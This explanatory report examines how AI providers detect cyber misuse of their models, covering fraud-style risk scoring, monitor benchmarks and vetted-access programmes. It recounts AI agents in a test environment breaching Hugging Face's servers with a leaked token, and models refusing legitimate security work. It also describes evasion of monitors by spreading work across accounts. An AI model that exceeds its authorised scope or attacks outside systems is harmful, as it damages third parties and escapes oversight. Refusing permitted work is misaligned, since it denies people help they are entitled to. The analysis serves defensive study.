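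The link between lateral movement and risk may come partly from how the researchers built the score. The score includes the attack's impact and the model's contribution, and both will tend to be higher when an attacker uses the model inside a victim's network.

The study has no legitimate accounts for comparison, so it can't provide a likelihood ratio for any signal. Lateral movement appeared in 6.5% of the banned accounts. As hypothetical examples, the ratio would be 650 if 0.01% of legitimate accounts showed similar behavior, but only about 3 if 2% did. The 2% figure could be realistic for IT administrators, who connect from one machine to another as part of their job.

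Like the published cases, the sample contains only attackers whom Anthropic caught. Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to catch the techniques that go with high scores, so those techniques may become more common in its next sample even if attackers don't change their behavior. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may also explain part of the rise in the share of accounts at medium risk or above, from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

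### Replaying the Hugging Face intrusion

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI tested whether the safeguards it had left off would have caught its agents. These tests are among the few public evaluations of a provider's detectors on a real intrusion, though they did not all use the same material.

OpenAI found that its cyber classifiers would have flagged the models' high-risk answers in ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking. But ExploitGym asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks, so the classifiers would presumably have flagged agents that stayed inside the test environment too. The result therefore doesn't show that the classifiers can tell an intrusion from an authorised exercise. Providers' safeguards also obstructed Hugging Face's own investigators.

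The closest test to a true replay used auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding tool Codex in which a second model examines any tool call that needs extra permissions before the call runs. OpenAI applied it to a set of logged runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. This is encouraging for companies worried about their own agents, but less relevant to detecting hostile API customers, who can write a scaffold without auto-review.

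The clearest evidence on timing comes from a monitor that reads a model's actions together with its chain of thought, the text the model writes as it reasons. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the version in use by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The alert that actually led OpenAI to the intrusion came on July 19, eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

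The agents' reasoning was unusually explicit. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token". Later models' reasoning may reveal less to a monitor, because they may have more control over how they write it. In tests on medium-length reasoning, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions about how to write its chain of thought 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident.

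OpenAI also had the advantage of hindsight because, while reviewing old runs, it had improved its monitors' ability to find the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. It does not say how much this helped in the replay. It also gives no false positive rate, so the replay does not show whether the monitors can distinguish an intrusion from legitimate long cyber tasks.

An earlier alert might not have stopped the agents. On June 27, a security tool detected one of OpenAI's agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they did not need to stop it. On July 5, they found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service, but the cyber tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes the same point in its headline.

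OpenAI believes that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. They might have, since some of them block activity automatically. But a replay can show only which recorded actions a detector would have flagged, not what the agents would have done after a block, and these agents were very persistent in looking for other routes.

### The misuse-monitoring benchmark

Unlike the Anthropic study and the OpenAI replay, an October 2026 benchmark by Pramod and colleagues includes harmless runs. It also marks the dangerous stretch of each harmful run. The researchers started with 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones, each split into smaller requests. They made harder versions of the harmful runs by inserting innocent requests between the steps. They also added 1,644 runs in which the agent refuses the harmful request, and 2,828 based on prompt injection, where an outsider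 hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email.

Each monitor read a run as it unfolded and scored it from 1 to 10 for suspicion. The researchers compared the monitors at thresholds that flagged no more than 10% of harmless runs. The table shows four monitors that ran on Gemma 4, an open-weight model. "On time" means the first flag fell within the marked stretch.

| What the monitor did | Split tasks: caught | Split tasks: on time | Injection: caught | Injection: on time |
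|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated the agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Read everything and rated the intent of the tasks | 96% | 17% | Too many false alarms | Too many false alarms |
| Read everything and rated the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Extracted relevant quotes, then rated those | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

Reading the earlier messages clearly helped with split tasks, which are the closest match to a hacking campaign. When the harmful instruction came from an outsider, rating the agent's action worked much better than rating the apparent intent of the tasks, and the intent monitor's false positive rate never fell below 63%.

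The last monitor used two model calls for each of the agent's messages, one to select quotes and one to judge them. Like summarisation, this gives the judge less to read. It had the best timing on split tasks, but half the time it still raised its first flag outside the right period or not at all.

Most of the badly timed flags were early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Counting flags up to four messages early as on time raised the on-time rate of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points. The original scores may penalize early flags too heavily for a provider looking for intrusions, which would rather find an attacker who is still exploring a network than one who already has the data. But acting on early flags would also interrupt more people whose work only looks like preparation for an attack.

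Most of the models tested as monitors also flagged 28 to 48% of the runs in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The benchmark counts these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. A provider might still want to record them, because a customer who keeps making harmful requests is worth watching even if the model refuses every time.

A false positive rate of 10% would be far too high for live traffic. OpenAI's test of its monitor for agents that exceed their instructions gives some idea of how much the number of flagged cases depends on the threshold. Across 54,218 simulated coding tasks, the monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra's behaviour as seriously wrong in 34 (0.063%) and gave milder flags in about 7,400 (13.6%). Some of these flags were correct, and the monitor was not meant to detect attackers, but a provider could manually review 34 cases much more easily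 than 7,400.

The timing results are also somewhat optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same runs on which they tested the monitors. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, the on-time rate for split tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average. The correct timing is itself uncertain, because language models labelled where the harm began. When two different models labelled the same 40 runs, they chose the same message only 67.5% of the time. The benchmark is also static, so it does not measure how the monitors would perform against an operator deliberately trying to avoid them.

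## Scoring risk the way card issuers do

Card issuers have combined weak signals into risk scores for decades. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) calls these suspicion scores. A high score means that a payment is unusual or resembles past fraud, which is a reason to investigate it but seldom proof. A model provider can copy much of this method. But an issuer usually learns from its customers which payments were fraudulent, while a provider often has no one who can confirm which activity was part of a hacking campaign.

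### From payment to label

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) describe a scoring system based on one their industrial partner used routinely. Suppose a thief uses stolen card details to buy a £400 phone online.

1. The shop's payment system sends an authorisation request. Within a few milliseconds, automatic checks confirm that the card is active, that the account has enough money, and that nobody has made too many attempts.
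2. Blocking rules refuse requests that are clearly fraudulent. They use only the request itself and no spending history, so they are fast, but they must also raise very few false alarms. The real rules are confidential. The researchers' made-up example refuses any online payment to an unsecured website.
3. If the payment passes, the issuer authorises it and then calculates features from the card's past use. These include the customer's average spending, the number of payments that day (often called velocity), previous payments at the same shop, and the place of the last purchase. A £400 phone is an ordinary purchase, but not for someone who normally spends £30 at a supermarket.
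4. Hand-written rules and a trained model score the payment. One rule might give 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after another on a different continent. The model learns from past payments that the issuer has labelled fraudulent or genuine, and it can weigh many features together.
5. The payments with the highest scores go into a queue. An investigator calls the cardholder, who says that they didn't buy a phone. The investigator blocks the card and checks its other recent payments.
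6. The investigator's finding becomes a label, and the issuer retrains the model at the end of the day. Other labels come from cardholders who notice a strange payment on their statement and dispute it. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, such as a month, the issuer treats it as genuine.

In this design, the model scores a payment after the issuer has authorised it, so the thief may get the phone, but the issuer can stop the next purchase.

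The features in step 3 depend on the period they cover. A yearly average can hide a burst of spending that a daily total would show. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020), a survey, covers both these summaries and newer models that take the sequence of payments as input.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested their approach on more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. With the best models, 35 to 39 of those cards were fraudulent. About three-quarters of the highest-scoring payments were fraudulent, but several of them often came from the same card. A provider should likewise measure its detector by counting accounts or campaigns rather than requests, because one noisy attacker could fill the queue with thousands of correctly flagged requests.

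The tests also showed that a model can rank payments well overall and still produce a poor queue. Two models scored 0.94 at separating fraudulent payments from genuine ones, but 25 of every 100 cards checked were fraudulent with one model and 37 with the other. The agent monitors that Pramod and colleagues preferred scored 0.95 on the same scale, but that score gives little indication of how many of a provider's top 100 alerts would be real.

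### Moving the method to API traffic

Each part of the card system has a rough equivalent at a model provider.

| Card issuer | Model provider | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the card and balance | Checks the key and credit | An attacker's own paid account passes |
| Counts payments per hour | Counts requests or tokens per hour | Legitimate agents often work in bursts |
| Knows the merchant | Reads which tools and systems the agent uses | The customer's software supplies these names |
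| Knows the place of purchase | Knows the network address | One key may run in several data centres at once |
| Calls the cardholder | Contacts the account owner | The owner may be the attacker |
| Receives disputes | Receives reports from victims | Victims rarely know which account attacked them |

Card issuers can flag a card used in person on two continents within an hour, because nobody can cross an ocean that fast. A model provider that applied the same rule to API traffic would mostly flag ordinary businesses, because a software company can run the same program in Virginia and Singapore at the same time.

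Bolton and Hand describe two kinds of telephone fraud that closely resemble the ways an attacker can get API access. In superimposed fraud, someone adds calls to an honest customer's account. In subscription fraud, someone opens an account under a false identity, and every call on it is fraudulent.

Using a stolen API key is like superimposed fraud, and card issuers' methods suit it well. The provider can compare new activity with the account's history of legitimate use, and the owner may complain about the bill. That complaint may come late or not at all, especially if the attacker rotates between keys, as GTG-50029 did.

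An attacker opening their own account is similar to subscription fraud against phone companies. The account has no history of legitimate use, so a model that looks for changes in behaviour may find none. Phone companies usually discover subscription fraud eventually because nobody pays the bill, but an operator running a hacking campaign may pay on time.

A provider could instead compare an account with others like it. *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis* (Weston, Hand and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that groups each account with others that have behaved similarly and flags it if it later departs from the group. The method needs no labels. If a new coding tool made every web designer's usage triple in the same week, the method would flag none of them, whereas comparing each customer with their own past would flag them all. A web designer whose agent starts testing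 passwords on other companies' servers would still stand out. However, an account that has attacked people from its first day may be grouped with security testers and may look normal among them.

Hacking campaigns resemble money laundering more than card fraud in some ways. Bolton and Hand note that it may take years to identify a transfer as laundering, and that a single transfer seldom looks suspicious, so investigators have to examine patterns across accounts, businesses and groups of businesses. A US Treasury system did this by using each piece of evidence to update the odds that an activity was illicit, and a provider can do the same with likelihood ratios. Bolton and Hand also mention the pessimistic view that only incompetent launderers get caught. A provider that trains its detector on past cases may likewise catch only incompetent attackers.

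### Labels that arrive late or never

Card issuers have to wait for most of their labels too. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues explain in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015) that investigators can check only a few alerts at first, and that labels for the vast majority of payments come later. In their 2017 tests, they assumed a delay of 7 or 15 days.

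In the study, training a separate model on each kind of label and averaging the two scores worked better than training one model on both kinds together. The single model found 25 fraudulent cards per 100 checked, because the few recent findings from investigators had little influence among the millions of older labels. Averaging the scores of separate models raised that to 37. A provider could likewise train a separate model on its small number of recently confirmed campaigns and average the scores.

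Unlike card issuers, model providers can't treat a lack of complaints as a sign of innocence. A cardholder who sees a strange £400 payment has a good reason to report it, so a month without a dispute is fairly strong evidence that a payment was genuine. The operator of a hacking campaign won't report its own requests, and a hacked company may not discover the intrusion for months. If it does find out, it will probably tell the police or a security firm, which may not know that the attacker used an AI model.

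If a provider labels every unflagged account legitimate, it trains its model to treat undetected attacks as normal. Suppose 30 accounts use an unusual technique, 20 of them belong to attackers, and the provider has caught two of those 20. Its training data will label two of the 30 accounts malicious, or 7%, when the true share is 67%. The next model will score the technique too low and probably miss more of the attackers who use it.

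Even the labels from investigations are skewed, because investigators examine only cases the current model flagged. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried a standard statistical correction that gives more weight to examples that resemble typical payments. The correction reduced the number of fraudulent cards found per 100 from 32 to about 26, because it gave the least weight to the riskiest payments, which the model most needed to learn from.

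A provider could also investigate accounts at random, but attackers are so rare that this would take a huge effort. If 50 attackers remain undetected among a million accounts, a random check of 1,000 has only about a 5% chance of including any of them. Checking accounts just below the threshold would probably find more, although it would still miss attackers with very low scores. Cases that outsiders discover are valuable partly because their discovery didn't depend on the provider's risk scores.

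Blocking creates another gap in the data. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, reports that the industry prevented £1.33 billion of card fraud in 2025, compared with £594.9 million lost. A bank can estimate what it prevented because it knows the amount of each refused payment and can ask the cardholder about it. A provider that refuses a request to scan a network does not learn whether the customer would have stolen a database or written a report for the network's owner.

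A card issuer could let through a small random share of suspicious payments to learn how many were genuine, and refund the victims of the fraudulent ones. A model provider that did the same with suspected intrusions might let someone attack a hospital. The provider could more safely test a new detector by running it silently on live traffic before letting it block anything. But existing safeguards would still block some requests, so the provider wouldn't learn what those requests would have led to.

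### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

Card fraud is rare. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, 17.06 million of the 111.05 billion payments made with European cards in 2024 were fraudulent. That is 0.015% of payments, and they made up 0.033% of the total value. By number, 0.068% of remote payments, such as online purchases, were fraudulent, compared with 0.003% of non-remote payments. In Britain, UK Finance figures for 2025 imply that fraudsters took about 5.7p of every £100 spent on cards.

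When the base rate is this low, even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people. Bolton and Hand give the example of a system that correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent records and 99% of legitimate ones. If one record in 1,000 is fraudulent, only about 9 of every 100 records the system flags will be fraudulent.

The precision of a detector, meaning the share of flagged accounts that are malicious, is

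*precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)*

where *π* is the base rate, *d* is the share of malicious accounts the detector catches, and *f* is the false positive rate. Take an invented provider with 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector that catches 95 of them.

| False positive rate | Legitimate accounts flagged | Malicious accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
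| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 95 | 90% |

At half an hour per review, the first row would take about 5,000 hours and the third fewer than 100. Catching more attackers barely changes the precision. A detector that flagged all 100 attackers with a 1% false positive rate would still have a precision of only 1%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about security software that monitors a company's own computers. Its example is a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If the software caught every intrusion and raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, about 66% of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of the intrusions, 58% of its alarms would be real.

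Axelsson worried that staff would learn to ignore the alarms. He cited studies of power stations, paper mills and similar workplaces, which suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security. A reviewer at a model provider can read the flagged conversation, so false alarms should be less frustrating than an unexplained light on a control panel. If half of the flagged accounts were malicious, that would be an excellent result for a review queue but a terrible one for automatic bans.

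A false positive rate also needs a time period. If the provider scores every account once a day and wrongly flags 0.01% of legitimate ones each time, it could flag about 36,000 different legitimate accounts over a year. The number would probably be lower, because the detector would flag the same unusual accounts repeatedly.

Providers will also struggle to confirm that their false positive rate is this low. Pramod and colleagues started with 583 harmless tasks. If a detector flagged none of 583 harmless runs, its true false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.5%. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a provider would need about 30,000 harmless examples with no false flags. It would also need to know that those examples were harmless, which is difficult when labels are missing.

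### Setting the threshold from costs

A provider has to decide how high a score must be before it acts. Let *p* be the probability that an account is malicious, *M* the cost of missing a campaign, and *B* the cost of wrongly blocking a customer. Leaving the account alone has an expected cost of *pM*, and blocking it has an expected cost of *(1 − p)B*. Blocking is cheaper when

*p > B / (B + M)*

which is the same as saying that the odds must be higher than *B* to *M*.

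If a missed campaign costs $1 million and a wrongful block costs $5,000, the provider should block any account that is more than about 0.5% likely to be malicious. In the earlier invented example, an account that used a port scanner had almost exactly that probability. Blocking all such accounts would save about $50 million by stopping 50 attackers and cost about $50 million by cutting off 9,999 legitimate customers.

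Few providers would accept that bargain, so $5,000 may be too low. A wrongful block can stop a customer's product from working and drive away other customers who hear about it.

The $1 million is even harder to estimate. Card issuers have good figures for their losses. UK Finance reports that the average card fraud case in 2025 cost £158. A hacking campaign may fail completely or cost its victims many millions, and the provider can't tell which from the first suspicious request.

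The provider may also bear little of the loss from an attack. Card customers in Europe bore 38% of card-fraud losses in 2024, according to the EBA and ECB, so others in the payment system had a direct financial reason to prevent fraud. The victim of a hacking campaign, by contrast, may have no relationship with the provider whose model the attacker used. A provider that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too high to protect others adequately.

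But *M* should include only the harm that a block would prevent. If an operator can switch to another account within an hour, blocking one account may prevent little harm. In this example, if the block prevented only 1% of the $1 million in harm, the threshold would rise from 0.5% to 33%.

Different responses should also have different thresholds. Suppose a review costs $50 and is always correct, and that blocking the attacker prevents the full $1 million loss. Reviewing an account is then worthwhile if the account has more than a 0.005% chance of being malicious. The average account at the invented provider has twice that chance, so by this formula all million accounts are worth reviewing. That would take about 500,000 hours and require the provider to read a huge amount of its customers' private work.

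Bolton and Hand suggest another way to choose a threshold. The company decides how many cases it can investigate, then tries to catch as many frauds as possible within that number. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues favour this approach because methods that put a high cost on missed fraud can produce too many false alarms for the investigators to handle.

Reviewing a fixed number of accounts makes the workload predictable, but the risk the provider accepts will vary. Reviewers may spend a quiet week on weak cases, then in a busy week never reach an account they would have banned the week before. A provider could keep some reviewers in reserve, or automatically pause the most dangerous accounts until someone can review them.

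### Adding up weak evidence

A campaign may send hundreds of very slightly suspicious requests without sending any that justifies a block on its own. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to judge this kind of evidence. His sequential probability ratio test multiplies the likelihood ratios of the observations as they arrive or, equivalently and more easily, adds their logarithms.

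The test stops when the total reaches an upper or lower limit. If *α* is the acceptable chance of flagging a legitimate account and *β* is the acceptable chance of missing an attacker, Wald's approximate limits are

*upper limit = ln((1 − β) / α)*

*lower limit = ln(β / (1 − α))*

Above the upper limit, the provider flags the account. Below the lower one, it clears the account. Between them, it keeps watching.

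Suppose 60% of an attacker's requests contain a system command, compared with 50% of a legitimate customer's. A request with a command adds ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, to the total. A request without one adds ln(0.4/0.5), or −0.22. An attacker's total rises by an average of about 0.02 per request, while a legitimate customer's falls by about the same amount.

The odds that an account is malicious start at about 1 to 10,000 in the invented provider. If the provider wants odds of 9 to 1 before it acts, which is a probability of 90%, the evidence must raise the odds by a factor of 90,000. The total therefore has to reach

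*ln(9 × 10,000) ≈ 11.4*

At 0.02 per request, this takes about 570 requests on average. An attacker working at the pace of Hugging Face's intruder would send that many in just under two hours.

If the likelihood ratios are correct, a legitimate account has at most a 1 in 90,000 chance of ever reaching this limit. The provider would on average wrongly flag at most about 11 of its 999,900 legitimate accounts. If it eventually flagged all 100 attackers, about nine in ten flagged accounts would be malicious, which matches the target.

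One strong signal can replace many weak ones. In the earlier illustration, using a password found on one company's server to enter another's had a likelihood ratio of 4,000, which adds 8.3 to the total, as much as 415 of the weak requests. So a provider would often do better to look for a few revealing actions than to collect more data about ordinary ones.

Wald's lower limit is risky for a provider, because an account that was legitimate last month may have a thief using its key today. If the owner's 1,000 ordinary requests have lowered the total to about −20, the thief could send about 1,570 requests before reaching the upper limit, instead of the 570 it would take from zero. The provider can prevent this by never letting the total fall below zero. But each legitimate account then gets unlimited chances to reach the upper limit by bad luck, so the 1 in 90,000 guarantee no longer holds.

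An operator can also spread the work over several accounts. If 20 accounts share the 570 requests equally, each sends about 28 and reaches a total of only 0.57. The odds for each account rise from 1:10,000 to about 1:5,700, which is far too low to justify a block or even a review. The provider can still add up the evidence, but only if it can tell that the accounts belong together.

The figure of 570 is also too low, because it assumes each request provides independent evidence. With a stateless API, each request resends the earlier conversation, so a provider that scores the full text of every request could count a single port scan at the start of a run a hundred times.

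Scoring only the new text does not completely solve this. An agent that has just run a system command is likely to run another, whether it is attacking a bank or fixing a printer, so the second command gives the provider less information than the first.

If requests come in runs of *m*, and the evidence from any two requests in a run has a correlation of *r*, a common approximation is that the provider needs about *1 + (m − 1)r* times as many requests as it would if each request gave independent evidence. With invented values of 20 requests per run and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 6.7, so the attacker could send about 3,800 requests before the provider had enough evidence.

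A provider that ignored the correlation would still see the total reach 11.4 after about 570 requests and conclude that the account was 90% likely to be malicious. Under the same approximation, the correct total would be only 1.7 and the odds that the account was malicious would be about 1 to 1,800, so the provider would be banning customers who were almost certainly innocent.

Scoring each run as a whole reduces this error and also lets the provider use the order of the actions as evidence. But runs by the same customer also resemble one another. A company that tests network security will produce similar suspicious evidence every working day, and repetition alone doesn't show that it is an attacker.

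## Authorised security testing and the cost of false alarms

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. Unlike intruders, these testers have the owner's permission, but API traffic does not show this. The permission usually covers only certain systems and dates, so a tester who moves on to a machine outside it becomes an intruder.

### Four hard cases

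The target machines in a hacking contest exist to be attacked, and so, similarly, did the software in ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking before they broke into Hugging Face. The agents had permission to attack that software but not Hugging Face's servers, and they used the same skills on both. To tell when the exercise became an intrusion, a monitor would have needed information about who owned each machine.

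Bug-bounty hunters have permission to test only part of a company's systems. Suppose a shop invites strangers to test its website but not its payment system, and a hunter's agent follows a link from one to the other and keeps testing. Only the address in the agent's commands changes. A provider could sometimes catch this, because many companies publish the scope of their bounty programmes. But the provider would have to rely on the address that the customer's software supplies, and most of the contracts that set the scope of hired tests are private.

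By contrast, an incident responder investigating a break-in clearly has permission, but sends requests full of attack commands, malware and stolen passwords. A better classifier could help, because the responder's agent mostly reads the attack commands without running them against anyone. The exception is a responder who runs malware in a sealed environment to see what it does.

The last case is an intruder who claims to be a tester, as GTG-1002 did. Language models seem to refuse more often when users make such claims, even true ones. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) tested language models on 2,390 real examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a contest in defending computer networks. The models refused more often when the user said that the task was authorised. They also refused requests containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests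 in neutral words.

All of these tasks were legitimate, so every refusal was a mistake. In live traffic, some people who claim authorisation are lying, so a model may be right to give the claim little weight. Refusing a request because of its keywords is harder to defend, because an attacker can use neutral words too.

### Could a better classifier settle it?

The argument that no classifier can fully separate testers from intruders has three premises.

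1. **Testers and intruders can send the same traffic.** This is true of single commands and often of whole runs, but less so of campaigns. A hired test normally ends with a report to the client, while a campaign may end with extortion. But by the time the agent writes a ransom note, the attacker already has the data.
2. **A classifier can use only the information the provider has.** This is true by definition, but the provider can collect more information, for example by checking who the customer is.
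3. **That information does not include permission.** This is usually true today. A tester could paste the contract into the conversation, but an intruder could forge one. The provider would have to confirm it with the owner of the target.

The conclusion holds for any testers and intruders whose traffic really is the same. Suppose 900 testers and 100 intruders produce identical trajectories. The likelihood ratio is 1, so every classifier gives all 1,000 the same score, and the provider can only block all of them or none.

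Now suppose the provider offers an identity check, which 800 of the testers and two of the intruders pass. Only about one in 400 verified customers is an intruder, compared with about half of the unverified ones. The check has helped far more than any improvement to the classifier could. But it has also given two intruders weaker safeguards and made the other 100 honest testers look much more suspicious. (These numbers are invented.)

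A provider can also ignore whether the user has permission and judge only the content of the request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) rates a request on five properties: how much it contributes to an attack, how dangerous that attack would be, how technically complex the task is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users are likely to ask for it. This can make a provider's decisions more consistent, but a tester and an intruder who make the same request will get the same answer.

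Refusing all offensive security work would also block a lot of defensive work. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, explained in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. An apparent flaw may be unreachable or depend on a rare configuration. Testers also need to attack the system to check that a repair works.

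### What verified-access programmes check

OpenAI and Anthropic reduce their safeguards for customers they have vetted. OpenAI announced its programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) and now divides it into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
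| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity and intended use, plus a hardware security key for individuals |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate review for more offensive work |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Evidence of real testing work, and controls such as staff background checks |
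| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government |

Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws, while penetration testing and developing exploits require Red Team Access. Independent bounty hunters can get only Defense Access, the lower tier. OpenAI has a similar restriction: individuals can apply only for Blue, and OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for Blue members unless their organisation also has Red.

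Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data for users in every tier. These bans are easier to enforce than a rule that depends on permission, because hardly any client would order such things.

Some people learn about the programmes only when a safeguard stops them. An engineer with 16 years of experience in server infrastructure wrote on bubbles.town that OpenAI's Codex flagged a session in which he was writing code to detect attacks and pointed him to Trusted Access. Verifying a customer's identity at this point doesn't show whether the flagged work was authorised.

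Even advance vetting rarely covers permission for a particular test. An in-house team applying for Anthropic's Red Team Access must promise that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic does not say that it contacts the owner about each one. OpenAI also leaves scope to its customers, though its policy counts acting "in excess of granted authorization" as cyber abuse.

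The programmes are better at preventing the use of stolen credentials. Defense Access requires customers to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026, it will not allow static or long-lived keys. An attacker in the GTG-50014 case used one stolen key for about three weeks, so a seven-day limit would have forced them to steal at least two more. The limit would not have helped much if the attacker still controlled the machine where the owner kept the new keys.

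Lending credentials is harder to prevent, because the person who holds them is cooperating. OpenAI forbids members to share or resell their access, and Anthropic requires Red Team members to use devices their organisation controls. A dishonest employee could still follow an outsider's instructions on one of those devices.

Proof of skill also doesn't show that someone will stay within scope. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access by having recent public credit for finding a software flaw, but one of the GTG-50014 attackers claimed to have earned bug bounties from two companies he had also extorted. Anthropic normally requires data retention so that it can keep monitoring members after it approves them.

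A provider could also ask the target's owner to confirm the test, perhaps by placing a code on the system. Anthropic already does something similar when a customer links a cloud account, requiring them to run a command that proves they administer it. But an intruder who already controlled the target could place the code too, and the customer's software could misreport which machine it was attacking.

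An independent body could also vet testers on behalf of many providers. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests this, along with regular renewal of access and, for the riskiest models, secured terminals in controlled buildings. Shared vetting would spare testers from applying to each provider separately, but it would still mostly certify people and firms rather than particular tests.

Verification also excludes some honest people. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusing an organisation that are unrelated to its conduct, such as the risk that a government could compel it to hand over access. OpenAI's programme is not available in every region. Some people who could apply are unwilling to. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes how Claude Code stopped him while he was fixing a security flaw in his own product. He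 objects to the wait, the data retention and the request for his passport.

### From a short delay to a ban

A provider that can't confirm permission still has several responses short of a ban, and the milder ones need less evidence.

The mildest measure is an extra automated check that can delay an answer. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a notice about such a check does not mean OpenAI has found a violation. If OpenAI withholds the answer, an API customer may receive an error labelled "cyber_policy", sometimes after part of the answer has arrived.

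The provider can also send the request to a weaker model, which lets ordinary work continue, though at lower quality. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison reports that Claude Fable 5 would not proofread his article about the Hugging Face intrusion and moved him to a less capable model.

Warnings and temporary suspension come next. Under OpenAI's API rules, a customer whose suspicious activity passes certain thresholds may lose access to the cyber-capable models for seven days, and can ask support to restore it sooner. The suspension may cover the customer's whole organisation unless the customer sends an identifier for each end user.

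Suppose a coding service has 2,000 users and one of them sets off the safeguards. A full seven-day suspension removes seven user-days of access if identifiers let the provider suspend only that user, and 14,000 if it suspends the whole service. The rules mention human review and warnings only for suspending an identified user, so suspending the whole service affects more innocent people but has weaker published protection.

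The quality of the appeal process matters most for bans, because they have no fixed end. Anthropic lets banned users log in and fill out an appeal form, and its Safeguards team can then investigate the account. But the reviewer may still be unable to tell whether the testing was authorised. If a tester sends a contract, the reviewer has only a more detailed claim of permission unless they contact the client.

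### How often providers ban the wrong people

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many bans it reverses. The first column comes from its report for the second half of 2025, and the second from its *System Trust and Reporting*, updated in July 2026.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
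| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Bans overturned per 100 appeals | 3.3 | 10.6 |

Bans rose nearly eightfold, but reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or both.

These figures don't show what share of bans were wrong. If every wrongly banned user had appealed and won, the share in early 2026 would be 0.4%. If the people who didn't appeal had been innocent as often as those who did, it would be about 11%, or 1.2 million accounts. The true share is probably much closer to 0.4%, because someone who opens hundreds of accounts to send spam has little reason to appeal. But some innocent people don't appeal either, and reviewers may wrongly reject the appeals of others.

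The totals also cover every kind of violation, including opening an account from an unsupported country. Bans for hacking are probably a small part of the totals, and Anthropic does not publish separate appeal figures for them. A much higher error rate among security testers could therefore go unnoticed.

OpenAI publishes less. Its *Trust & transparency* page counts government requests and child-safety reports but gives no overall number of bans, appeals or reinstatements. Its European report for 2025 covers enforcement, but the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* does not include the API among the services covered and explains that OpenAI counted warnings as suspensions.

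Most evidence of wrongful cyber blocks therefore comes from the people affected. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, complained in June that Fable rejected even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post, according to poweredbyai.app's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). A recruiter wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, that he lost his account after pasting in the résumés of candidates for security jobs. He said OpenAI rejected his appeal with a form letter. In another thread, *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, a user who said he had Trusted Access reported losing his account even though he hadn't changed how he used it.

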